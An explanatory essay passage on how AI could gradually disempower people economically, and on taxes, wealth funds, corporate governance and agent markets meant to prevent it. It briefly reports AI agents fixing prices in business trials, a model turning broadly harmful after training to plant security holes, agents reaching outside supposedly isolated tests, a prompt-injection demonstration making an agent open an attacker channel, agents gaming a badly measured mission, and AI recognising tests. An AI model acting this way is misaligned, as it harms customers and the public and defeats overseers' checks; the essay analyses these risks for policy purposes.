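The second household is twice as rich as before, but its income has fallen from the average to a fifth of the average. The same change for people as a whole would be relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people living on capital income or a basic income while AI systems control more of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. Companies would then increasingly build things for AI systems, such as computing centres doing calculations that no person understands or wants.

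Competition for land, energy and raw materials could cause absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet basic needs. For example, if the incomes in the table are measured in manufactured goods and rent rises as fast as output, a home that used to cost 25 now costs 250. The second household can't afford it on 198. The first household can afford it with the levy, but has only 23 left for everything else, compared with 75 before.

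Companies might also stop making things that only people need. Suppose a medicine factory costs $50 million a year to run, and 500,000 patients each pay $100. If only 50,000 patients can still afford the medicine, the factory has to charge each of them $1,000 to cover its costs. Some of them then stop buying it, and the factory may close even though the medicine is no harder to make than before.

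Finally, people might no longer be able to take part in economic decisions because markets are too fast or too complicated to follow. Kulveit and colleagues compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Some things could stay abundant throughout, so people might have excellent entertainment but be unable to afford housing.

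### Whether the owners would still be people

The researcher Tom Davidson finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he points out that income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could run more copies until wages fell to the cost of computing. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

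On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with nearly everything. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI systems work as intended and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own anything, since owners can fully automate a business and still collect the profits, as Christiano argued about the production web.

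Jan Kulveit replied that people own things only as long as a state enforces their ownership. Davidson answered that this is already true, so he didn't see why it would matter more when income comes from capital. Another participant gave a good reason why it would. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but if everyone lived on capital income, anyone who lost it might starve, as a pensioner might today if he lost his pension.

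Kulveit also doubts that ordinary savers could buy a fair slice of an economy changing so fast. An index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list, normally covers companies already on the stock market, and most people can't legally invest in the leading private AI companies. One of Davidson's defenders objected that AI systems face the same restriction, so it favours the few people allowed to invest, not AI systems.

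That restriction may soon matter less, because Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the offering could happen very soon, and OpenAI plans its own for 2027. But private investors had already valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, so small savers would have missed the growth up to that point.

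Kulveit objects that people might own capital in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Someone in the discussion pointed out that English kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought Parliament over it and was executed. Owners of AI companies would presumably resist too. An ordinary saver with an index fund has less power to resist, and she is already rather like a modern king because she receives the dividends while a fund manager usually casts her shareholder votes.

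Davidson tried to argue against his own view. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries. People buy AI systems that flatter them and play down bad news, and they gradually accept AI systems spending some resources on their own projects. Anyone who objects uses AI less and falls behind. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, though it requires AI systems that are at least mildly misaligned.

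He is right that, unless the law changes or the machines disobey, what they earn belongs to somebody. But Kulveit has the better argument about whether owners would still control what they own. Without a levy, the first household in the table gets 83 whether the rest goes to a few thousand billionaires or to AI systems, so the difference hardly matters to that household.

### What an AI system can own

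Current law supports Davidson's assumption. No major economy recognises an AI system as a legal person, so it can't own a house or sue anyone. If it agrees to a contract, the contract binds the person or company using it. Courts in the United States and Britain have refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler name his AI system as the inventor on patents. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause, but the European Union never created it. Utah and Idaho have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

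Companies are legal persons, though, and an AI system can decide what a company does with its property. Large amounts of capital already have no human owner. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and nobody owns the foundation. It resembles the automated charity that Alexander imagined, but it has a human board and gives money to science.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow something close to an AI owner. A founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Even if courts rejected it, an AI system could control a great deal of capital through a company whose human owners never checked what the system did.

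### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a whole population, so people receive capital income without buying shares themselves. Alaska and Norway built theirs from oil money. Alaska's has paid residents roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year, according to *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* (Tom's Hardware). Norway uses its fund to help pay for public services instead of sending cheques. Norway's fund is worth more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). Spending 3% of that a year would give the government about $11,700 per person.

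The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's yearly dividend to residents hadn't reduced overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend is too small to live on, however, so people might respond differently to a payment that replaced their wages.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The $7 trillion fund would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. That is about $1,000 for each American, a small fraction of an ordinary wage. The payment would grow with the companies, so the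 fund would matter most if AI took over most work.

Existing shareholders, including pension funds and employees with stock, would bear the tax. Taking half of today's shares doesn't change what the companies have already built. But if a start-up had to hand over half of its stock when it reached $200 million in revenue, its founders might sell it early, split it up or move abroad. Critics also warn that the tax could distort markets and reduce innovation (Business Report, *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*).

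Fortune (2026) reports that a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. It could use the public's shareholder votes to block company decisions that it thought bad for the country. This would give people some control as well as income, but it would also create a conflict of interest, because a government that pays every voter a dividend from AI companies has a reason not to regulate them strictly. The New Republic makes the related objection that the public would profit from data centres and job losses that many people oppose. The same conflict could arise from a much smaller stake, such as the 5% of its shares that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government (Abdullahi, 2026).

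The American government already has some experience as a shareholder. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion, with no chief investment officer overseeing them. The largest chip investment, $8.9 billion in Intel, rose in value to as much as $61 billion and then fell by about $20 billion within weeks. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, by contrast, spreads its money over thousands of companies, so a fall in any one of them would usually do the fund little damage.

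Zuckerman objects that Norway invested a surplus, while an American fund would use borrowed money. This objection is strong if the government buys shares, but weaker against Sanders's bill, which would take them as a tax, though the government could still use those shares to reduce its debts instead. Zuckerman also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI like the idea partly because it could protect them from regulation and Chinese competition.

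### Giving people shares of their own

A government can instead give each person some capital directly. Under a 2025 law, the United States is putting $1,000 into an investment account for every child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, that becomes about $3,400 by age 18. The money goes into funds that track American shares, so Kulveit's worry about index funds applies here too, at least until the big AI companies are on the stock market.

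Taxpayers pay for these grants, and the child gets an asset that a later government can't quietly spend. The owner can still sell it and spend the money, however. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. Well-connected buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Alaskans can't sell their share of the state's fund, which keeps poor residents from making the same mistake but also from using their share to start a business.

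A grant could bar recipients from selling the assets and pay out only the returns. In the example of the four households, a family on $60,000 would need about $8,700 in such an account to break even. Giving that much to 340 million Americans would cost about $3 trillion. This would only offset the fall in wages, so people without other capital would still get little of the tenfold growth.

### Taxes on capital and on AI use

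Governments now depend heavily on taxes on work. Korinek and Lockwood, whose analysis Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, summarise, give a formula for the most that such taxes can raise:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = s / (1 + εs)

Here, s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60% to about 5% when it is 5%. No tax rate on wages could then pay for schools and hospitals, so governments would have to tax something else.

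The obvious thing to tax is capital income, which is 95% of the total in the example. The 20% levy would raise a lot even if owners responded by investing less. If capital income ended up a quarter lower, each household would still get 143 instead of 190. The levy could lose more revenue if companies moved profits abroad. Irwin and colleagues note that technology companies can transfer their software and patents to affiliates in low-tax countries and record their profits there. A levy in the United States also would not help workers in Kenya who lose their jobs to American AI systems.

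Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to deal with this. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge customers by the token. If a user's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10%, the AI company owes 10 cents to the government of the country where the user is. Kenya could then collect the tax on use in Kenya even if the model ran in Virginia. The company that runs the computers would check the token count. If that check failed, officials would charge a standard rate for that type of model or inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that only the inspection would work at present, and that a company running an open model on its own machines could avoid the tax.

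Part of the tax would fall on users. Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could shut out people who can barely afford AI and that some useful purchases wouldn't happen. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

A bigger weakness is that the tax applies only to final consumption. A person who pays for a chatbot would be taxed, but a bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents would not. Economists generally favour leaving production untaxed, but doing so here exempts most of the AI use that replaces workers. An ordinary sales tax would at least cover the goods that automated companies sell to people. Neither tax would collect anything from a production web whose companies traded only with each other. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would need to tax AI capital itself once AI systems consumed resources as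 well as producing them.

The main alternative to a token tax is a tax on computing operations, which are easier to count. Irwin and colleagues object that if a developer halved the computing behind each answer, revenue from this tax would also halve, while a token tax would raise the same amount. But their token tax is a percentage of the bill, so if competition led developers to pass the saving on to customers, its revenue would halve too.

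### What companies have promised

Companies can also promise to share extreme profits before they have made them. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which an AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits if those profits ever reached something like 1% of the world's output. Such a promise costs little when a company makes it, because the profits are unlikely, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that had become that rich.

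The newest pledges involve shares instead. In 2026, Anthropic pledged to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve, according to Boston 25 News. If Anthropic were valued at $1 trillion, the fund would hold $50 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide about $7 for each American, or 30 cents for each person in the world. The yearly payout could fund a lot of medical research, but it couldn't replace anyone's wages. Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting its other commitments.

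Current owners bear most of the cost of such a pledge, because later buyers know about it and pay less for their shares. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told the Associated Press that the announcement helps investors to "know what they're buying". In April OpenAI proposed a broader arrangement, a national Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay returns directly to people. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has separately committed $1 billion to grants.

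Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company, which can make payments to individuals that a charity couldn't. Unlike a foundation, it won't be legally required to pay out 5% of its assets each year, and it will have to disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, described the pledge as an intention to do things later "rather than an act now". Anthropic hasn't yet said who will choose the beneficiaries, and households that lose their wages would have no legal right to the money.

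## Changing what companies are told to maximise

Taxes, public funds and pledges share out profit after companies have made it. Owners could also give a company a different goal from the start, so that the AI agent running it has no reason to cheat suppliers or poison a river.

Owners can measure profit, which is its great advantage as a goal. If they tell a manager to earn as much as possible, they can check the accounts and dismiss him if he does badly. If they also tell him to be good to the town, he can excuse almost any loss by saying it helped the town. In a 1970 article the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers work for the owners, who generally want "to make as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules" of society. He counted both law and ethical custom among those rules. Owners who want to do good can give away their dividends, and governments can deal with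 pollution.

### Shareholders who want more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that managers should do what the owners want but deny that owners want only money. They ask why someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same.

Friedman's division of labour works well for charity, because shareholders can give away a dollar as easily as the company can. It works badly when a company does damage that its shareholders can't cheaply undo. For example, Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings could spend their dividends on gun-control campaigns, but having Walmart stop selling high-capacity magazines may be more effective.

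Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to maximise shareholders' welfare, and to find out what shareholders want by letting them vote. Suppose a dirty production method earns $60 million more than a clean one and does $100 million of damage to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage some weight λ, between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she counts it as much as her own money). She votes for the clean method if

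λ > extra profit / damage = 60/100 = 0.6

In the model, none of the damage reaches the shareholders, so λ measures how much she cares. Selfish shareholders could also reject the dirty method, but only if they suffered more than 60% of the damage, which is unlikely if they live far from the factory.

Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* points out that a vote also makes it harder for managers to pass off their own preferences as ethics. If shareholders care only about money, they will vote for the dirty method and the company will maximise profit, as Friedman wanted. But some seem to care about other things too. Hart and Zingales's later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a dramatic increase in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes at the expense of market value.

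A takeover can turn a company dirty even when most of its shareholders might have voted against it. Suppose the company is worth $100 million clean and $160 million dirty. A bidder offers to buy all the shares at a $130 million valuation and announces that, if he wins, he will make any remaining shareholders sell at a $110 million valuation. A small shareholder knows that her decision won't settle the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets more by selling now. If it fails, she can sell to the bidder at the $130 million valuation and buy back at $100 million. So everyone sells. A bid to clean up a dirty company would lose money, because the bidder would pay $160 million for a company and make it worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They note that American courts and companies' own defences now make such bids difficult, but that many boards and fund managers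 still believe they have a duty to maximise financial value.

Competition can reduce what good conduct costs shareholders. In the example, suppose the company makes 60 million units, which cost $4 each with the dirty method and $5 with the clean one. At a price of $10, staying clean costs shareholders $60 million. If competition pushes the price down to $4.20, the clean method would lose money, so the company would have to close to avoid using the dirty one. Its shareholders would then give up only the $12 million profit from the dirty method, and they would vote to close if λ were above 0.12. This partly answers Critch's fear that competition drives good conduct out. But a dirty rival may take over the closed company's customers and do the damage anyway.

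### When few people own the shares, or none do

With one vote per share, a person who owns 51% of a company decides alone. She chooses the dirty method if her λ is 0.3 and the clean one if it is 0.9, whatever the other shareholders want. Concentrated ownership therefore makes everyone else depend on a few people's consciences, though it doesn't always make companies worse. People who own no shares have no vote, including those who live beside the river.

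Most shareholders already vote through someone else. When Friedman wrote, households directly held 80% of the shares in public companies. By 2017 they held 27%, according to Hart and Zingales, and institutions such as pension funds held 60%. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds poll their members, or that savers could choose index funds that promise to vote a certain way.

Hart and Zingales don't discuss owners that aren't human, but their formula also applies to such owners. An automated fund told only to maximise its returns has a λ of zero and will vote for the dirty method however great the damage. In the earlier example of unequal saving, people's share of wealth fell below half after about 73 years. If votes followed wealth and the accumulators cared only about returns, the accumulators would win every vote from then on. An automated fund with human members could poll those members,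 as any other fund can, so who gives the fund instructions matters more than whether a person or a program casts its votes.

### Profit with rules attached

Governments mostly leave profit as the goal and add rules against the worst ways of earning it. Alexander thought this would fail with very capable AI, because a clever enough system will always find a loophole. In his post on Slate Star Codex, he observed that companies already look for loopholes because the rules go against their basic goal. Suppose an AI-run company would profit from paving over the Amazon, but its programmers tell it to obey local laws and Brazil bans the paving. The company could still profit if it found a way round the ban, so it has a reason to look for one. It might cover the forest floor with gravel, or pay for a campaign to repeal the law. Alexander takes the objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who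 doubted that anyone could control a superintelligent system by giving it a goal and a list of prohibitions.

"Always" is too strong, because a loophole also has to be worth using. If the paving would earn $10 million and the cheapest way round the ban costs $12 million, the company will obey. But a more capable system might find a way that costs $2 million, so a rule that has worked for decades against human managers could stop working even if its wording stays the same. Lawmakers can close each loophole, provided they notice it in time and the damage is reversible.

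Contract theory supports part of Alexander's argument. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every situation, and practically all contracts are incomplete. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the problem of specifying an AI system's reward, citing Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who developed the comparison in 2019. If no contract can cover every situation, a list of prohibitions can't either.

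People work under incomplete contracts every day without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is because laws and customs fill the gaps. A removal man whose contract mentions only boxes will still walk around a vase, because he knows what any customer would want. A robot rewarded for each box it delivers has no such reason to avoid the vase. On this view, an AI agent needs to understand and accept the unwritten terms, and a longer list of rules is a poor substitute.

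### Why measured goals crowd out the rest

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts can lead workers to neglect the others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers have a reason to neglect curiosity, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose a factory manager divides 40 hours a week between sales and safety checks, and each hour she moves from checks to sales adds $50 to profit and $80 to the harm from accidents that nobody will trace to the factory. A bonus based on profit encourages her to spend all 40 hours on sales.

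Holmström and Milgrom proposed weakening the bonus, or replacing it with a fixed salary, when an important part of the job can't be measured. This works if the manager is willing to do some of both the measured and the unmeasured work without a bonus.

Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, while developers can in theory design an AI agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. With enough computing power, an agent could make every sales call and every safety check, so goals that compete only for a manager's time would conflict less. But many goals compete for money, as paying refunds did in the vending trials, and working faster doesn't remove that conflict. For an agent, the equivalent of a fixed salary might be an instruction to earn a 6% return and then put customers and neighbours first. A company with such a goal would probably grow more slowly than one told to earn as much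 as possible.

Owners could also measure the damage and subtract it from profit. If shareholders voted for a weight of 0.65, the agent's score would be profit minus 0.65 times the damage. The dirty method would then score 60 − 65 = −5, and the agent would reject it. But if the agent also estimates the damage and puts it at $90 million instead of $100 million, the score becomes 60 − 58.5 = 1.5, and the agent accepts it. A 10% error is small for an estimate of environmental damage, and an agent judged by its score gains from underestimating the damage, so somebody independent would have to measure it.

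### Models trained on broad norms

Today's models differ from the single-goal system Alexander imagined. They first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them to follow general norms such as honesty and reward them for completing tasks. That training might supply the unwritten terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI systems would need.

In the business trials, GPT-6 Astra never lied when told to make money, so a profit goal doesn't always override a model's norms. But Claude Opus 5 fixed prices after recognising that this could be illegal.

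Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues that shows how far the effects of training can spread. The researchers trained a language model to put security holes into code without being asked to. After this training, the model suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it hadn't done before. A company that trains its sales agent to hide fees could therefore make the agent less honest about everything else. Good habits might spread in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that. Hadfield and Koh also cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences at all.

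International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warns investors its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A company has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, but this one is consistent with what happened in the trials.

Owners can at least question an AI manager more thoroughly than a human one. They could offer it hundreds of imaginary projects that each earn $60 million and do between $10 million and $1 billion of damage, and see where it starts to refuse. If it starts refusing when the damage passes $100 million, its λ is about 0.6. The test would fail if the agent recognised it and behaved better than usual.

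### Benefit corporations

Some companies have written a second goal into their charters. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* explains that Maryland passed the first law creating this form in 2010 and that Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, later passed its own. "B Corp" status is different, because it is a private certification. Unlike a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation can pay profits to its shareholders, with no cap on the amount.

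The law requires a balance but doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. An AI manager with this duty could defend almost any decision, as a human board can. Hart and Zingales were sceptical for a similar reason. American courts rarely overrule a board even when its only goal is money, and it would be harder still to prove that directors had neglected a mission. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so the people beside the polluted river can't.

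It is hard to tell whether the benefit corporation form changes what companies do. Founders who choose it probably already care more about their mission, so a benefit corporation that behaves well might have behaved just as well as an ordinary corporation. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares three AI developers: Google, whose parent company is an ordinary corporation; OpenAI, a public benefit corporation that grew out of a nonprofit; and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust attached. She concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. However, all three are also competing in the same extremely expensive field, so her finding may reflect that competition more than their legal forms.

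### OpenAI

After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has held 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all the company's directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Bracy (2026) reports in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share, Class N, would keep the Foundation in control of the board even if it sold its entire stake. This arrangement protects the mission from outside investors, as long as the Foundation's own directors put the mission first.

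Many of those directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI governs itself, because it has to publish so little.

The Foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who argued with Critch about the production web, became a Foundation director in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Normally, though, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

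In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power and fired Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and within four days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left. An independent review found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so the firing wasn't a direct test of the mission. But it showed that a board's legal power can be of little use if the staff won't accept its decision. A company staffed by AI agents might have no such revolt, which would help a board abandon its mission as much as enforce it.

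### Anthropic

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and separates the right to profits from most of the power over the company.

| Type of share | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
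| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| Class F | The seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| Class A | Public investors and others | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| Class E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | No |

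Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so they have a large financial stake. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters.

The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but it can replace most of the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing that explicitly states who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like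 a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The founders' extra votes won't last forever. If fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds the Class F share for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider couldn't replace the whole board at once. Hart and Zingales list staggered boards, special voting shares and like-minded directors among the ways a founder can protect a mission, and Anthropic uses all three. These protections also make it hard for outsiders to correct the founders and trustees if they are wrong.

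Anthropic tells investors that it may delay or give up profitable opportunities for its mission. But according to thezvi, it also tells them that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can improve themselves, and it won't slow the development of frontier AI on its own. Its charter can free directors from pressure to maximise profit, but Anthropic still needs enough money and customers to keep up with its rivals.

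The duty to balance interests also falls on the directors, who may not pass it on to an AI agent working several levels below them. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of its office shop, it told Claude to generate profits.

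## Rules built into markets of AI agents

A company's charter or profit goal binds only that company. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose writing human aims into the rules of the markets where AI agents trade. An agent told only to make money would then have to earn it by doing what those rules reward, no matter who owned it.

### Sandbox economies

A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Tomašev and colleagues classify these economies by their origin and permeability. People may design one, or it may arise spontaneously as companies and households adopt agents. Permeability is how much the sandbox and the human economy can affect each other.

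Researchers built Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace deliberately, and it is almost impermeable because its customers are simulated. Nobody designed the economy formed by agents that buy shoes with their users' bank cards, and it is so permeable that the agents are in effect part of the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues want a deliberate market that is partly permeable, with a boundary that people control. A completely sealed market would be useless, because nobody outside could benefit from what the agents did.

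They expect that, by default, markets of AI agents will form spontaneously and be permeable, meaning open to the ordinary economy, because no single company or government controls how open they are. Suppose ten online shops agree to serve agents only through a separate, closely watched market. If one starts taking ordinary card payments from agents, it takes sales from the other nine, which then have a reason to do the same.

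The payments industry is already moving this way. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things, according to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase, but the agent pays with ordinary money. Australia's industry department commissioned the report, which doesn't commit the government to anything.

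### A currency for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could trade in their own currency. Agents could pay each other in it at any speed, but could exchange it for dollars or computing power only under certain rules, perhaps with people supervising.

Suppose agents hold credits worth $100 million, and a fault in a popular model makes them all try to sell on the same day. Without a limit, the exchange would need $100 million at once. If the rules let agents sell only 1% of the credits each day, the exchange would need $1 million that day, and its operators would have time to find the fault.

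The limit also causes problems when there is no crash. A hotel that accepts credits but pays its cleaners in dollars would have to wait for its money, so it would charge agents more or turn them away. A boundary that protects people better from a crash therefore makes the market less useful.

People want the sandbox to contain crashes but remain permeable to their own influence. In Critch's production web scenario, companies escape regulators partly by switching to digital currencies. An agent currency could let agents do the same unless people can read the records, change the rules and close the exchange.

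A separate currency doesn't stop an agent from reaching the outside world in other ways. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which builds on the sandbox proposal, recommends that designers define, monitor and control every channel in and out. It calls the conflict between safety and usefulness the "leakage problem". In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached outside systems. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat connection, through which an attacker could send it messages.

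### Two bids for one room

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two people whose agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent pays the other for giving way, and the agent that gave way can spend the payment on something its user wants more.

Suppose Ingrid has $10,000 a year for leisure and Paul has $1,000. Ingrid would give up a tenth of her budget to get the room, and Paul would give up two-fifths of his. Whoever gets it also pays the hotel its usual price, so the agents are bidding only for priority. The higher bidder wins and pays the amount of the lower bid, which Ingrid and Paul then split equally. In the second auction, each person instead has 100 credits that nobody can buy with dollars.

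| | Budgets that follow wealth | Equal budgets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ingrid's bid | $1,000 | 10 credits |
| Paul's bid | $400 | 40 credits |
| Who gets the room | Ingrid | Paul |
| Winner's payment, before sharing | $400 | 10 credits |
| What the loser receives | $200 | 5 credits |

If wealthier people get larger budgets, Ingrid gets the room, even though Paul would give up a larger share of his budget for it. With equal budgets, Paul gets it, and Ingrid has 105 credits for her other requests.

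The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division of goods by an "envy test". A division passes if nobody would rather have someone else's goods and leftover money than their own. The second auction passes because neither Paul nor Ingrid would rather have what the other has. Paul has the room and 95 credits. Ingrid values the room at 10 credits, so what he has is worth 105 to her, the same as what she has. Paul values what he has at 135 credits and what she has at 105. The first auction fails because Paul would much rather have the room and Ingrid's remaining $9,800 than his own $1,200.

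The equal result may not last if people can resell what they win for ordinary money. After the second auction, Ingrid could offer Paul $500 for the room. It is worth $400 to him and $1,000 to her, so both would gain. A rule against such deals would block a trade that both people want. Without that rule, Ingrid, who is richer, again gets the room, but Paul receives $500 instead of $200 because the equal budgets made the room his to sell. Equal budgets can therefore help poorer people even if the room is resold for ordinary money.

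A hotel would have little reason to join, though, when it could sell priority for dollars and keep the money. The auction suits resources that people already share, and Tomašev and colleagues mainly have in mind computing power, data and places in a queue.

Equal budgets also don't make the agents equally skilled. If Ingrid's agent guessed that Paul's would bid 40 credits, it could bid 38 instead of 10, and she would receive 19 credits for losing. As in negotiation, the better agent gets more for its user. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, get nothing unless the designers provide for them separately.

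When the same people compete repeatedly, they can benefit later from giving way now. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a system in which users bid with tokens called karma and winners pay the market-clearing bid. The system then redistributes the payments among users, which keeps the average balance constant and lets someone who gives way today bid more tomorrow. Self-driving cars could use karma to decide which goes first at a junction. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which self-interested agents can reach an efficient and fair division if they take the future into account, at least when they are all alike.

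### Markets with a mission

Because an auction only allocates existing resources, Tomašev and colleagues use another idea to guide what agents work on. They borrow the economist Mariana Mazzucato's concept of a "mission economy", in which governments shape markets around a public goal, such as slowing climate change. Agents would earn currency for contributing to the goal, and programs would check their work and release the payments. If an agent relied on another agent's weather forecast and a third agent's soil data, each would get a share of the credit, which would encourage agents to specialise.

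Tomašev and colleagues suggest sharing out water in a farming district as one pilot project. Suppose the district pays one credit for every 1,000 litres a farm saves. A farm's agent cuts its metered use by 500,000 litres and pumps the same amount from a well without a meter. It earns 500 credits, and the district saves no water. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents may exploit a badly measured mission in this way. Holmström and Milgrom found the same problem in bonuses for human workers.

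Someone also has to choose the mission. A farmer who needs water for an orchard and a family downstream may disagree about how much the district should save, and they can't leave the decision to the market, because its rewards depend on which mission is chosen. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people will agree on missions through suitable democratic processes, but they don't design one. They also cite critics who say that missions tend to oversimplify problems, involve top-down decisions with too little consultation, and favour chosen industries. One mission can also hurt another, for example when an environmental policy holds back growth in a poor country.

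Missions would help people steer the economy only if those affected could choose them and later change them. If the company running the market chose them, agents could obey perfectly and still serve that company. Tomašev and colleagues think local communities might find it easier to agree on goals, and could issue their own currencies, perhaps backed by shared computing power. Several small currencies would also limit how far a single failure spreads.

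### Credentials

An agent needs to know whom it is dealing with before it pays. A verifiable credential, which is a digitally signed statement, can help. For example, a marketplace can use a secret key to sign a statement that a selling agent has completed 500 orders, and the seller keeps the statement. A buyer's agent can then use the marketplace's public key to check that the marketplace signed the statement and that nobody has altered it. The buyer still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

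Related techniques could protect buyers' privacy. An agent could prove that it can afford an $80 jacket without revealing that its user would pay up to $500, information a seller could exploit.

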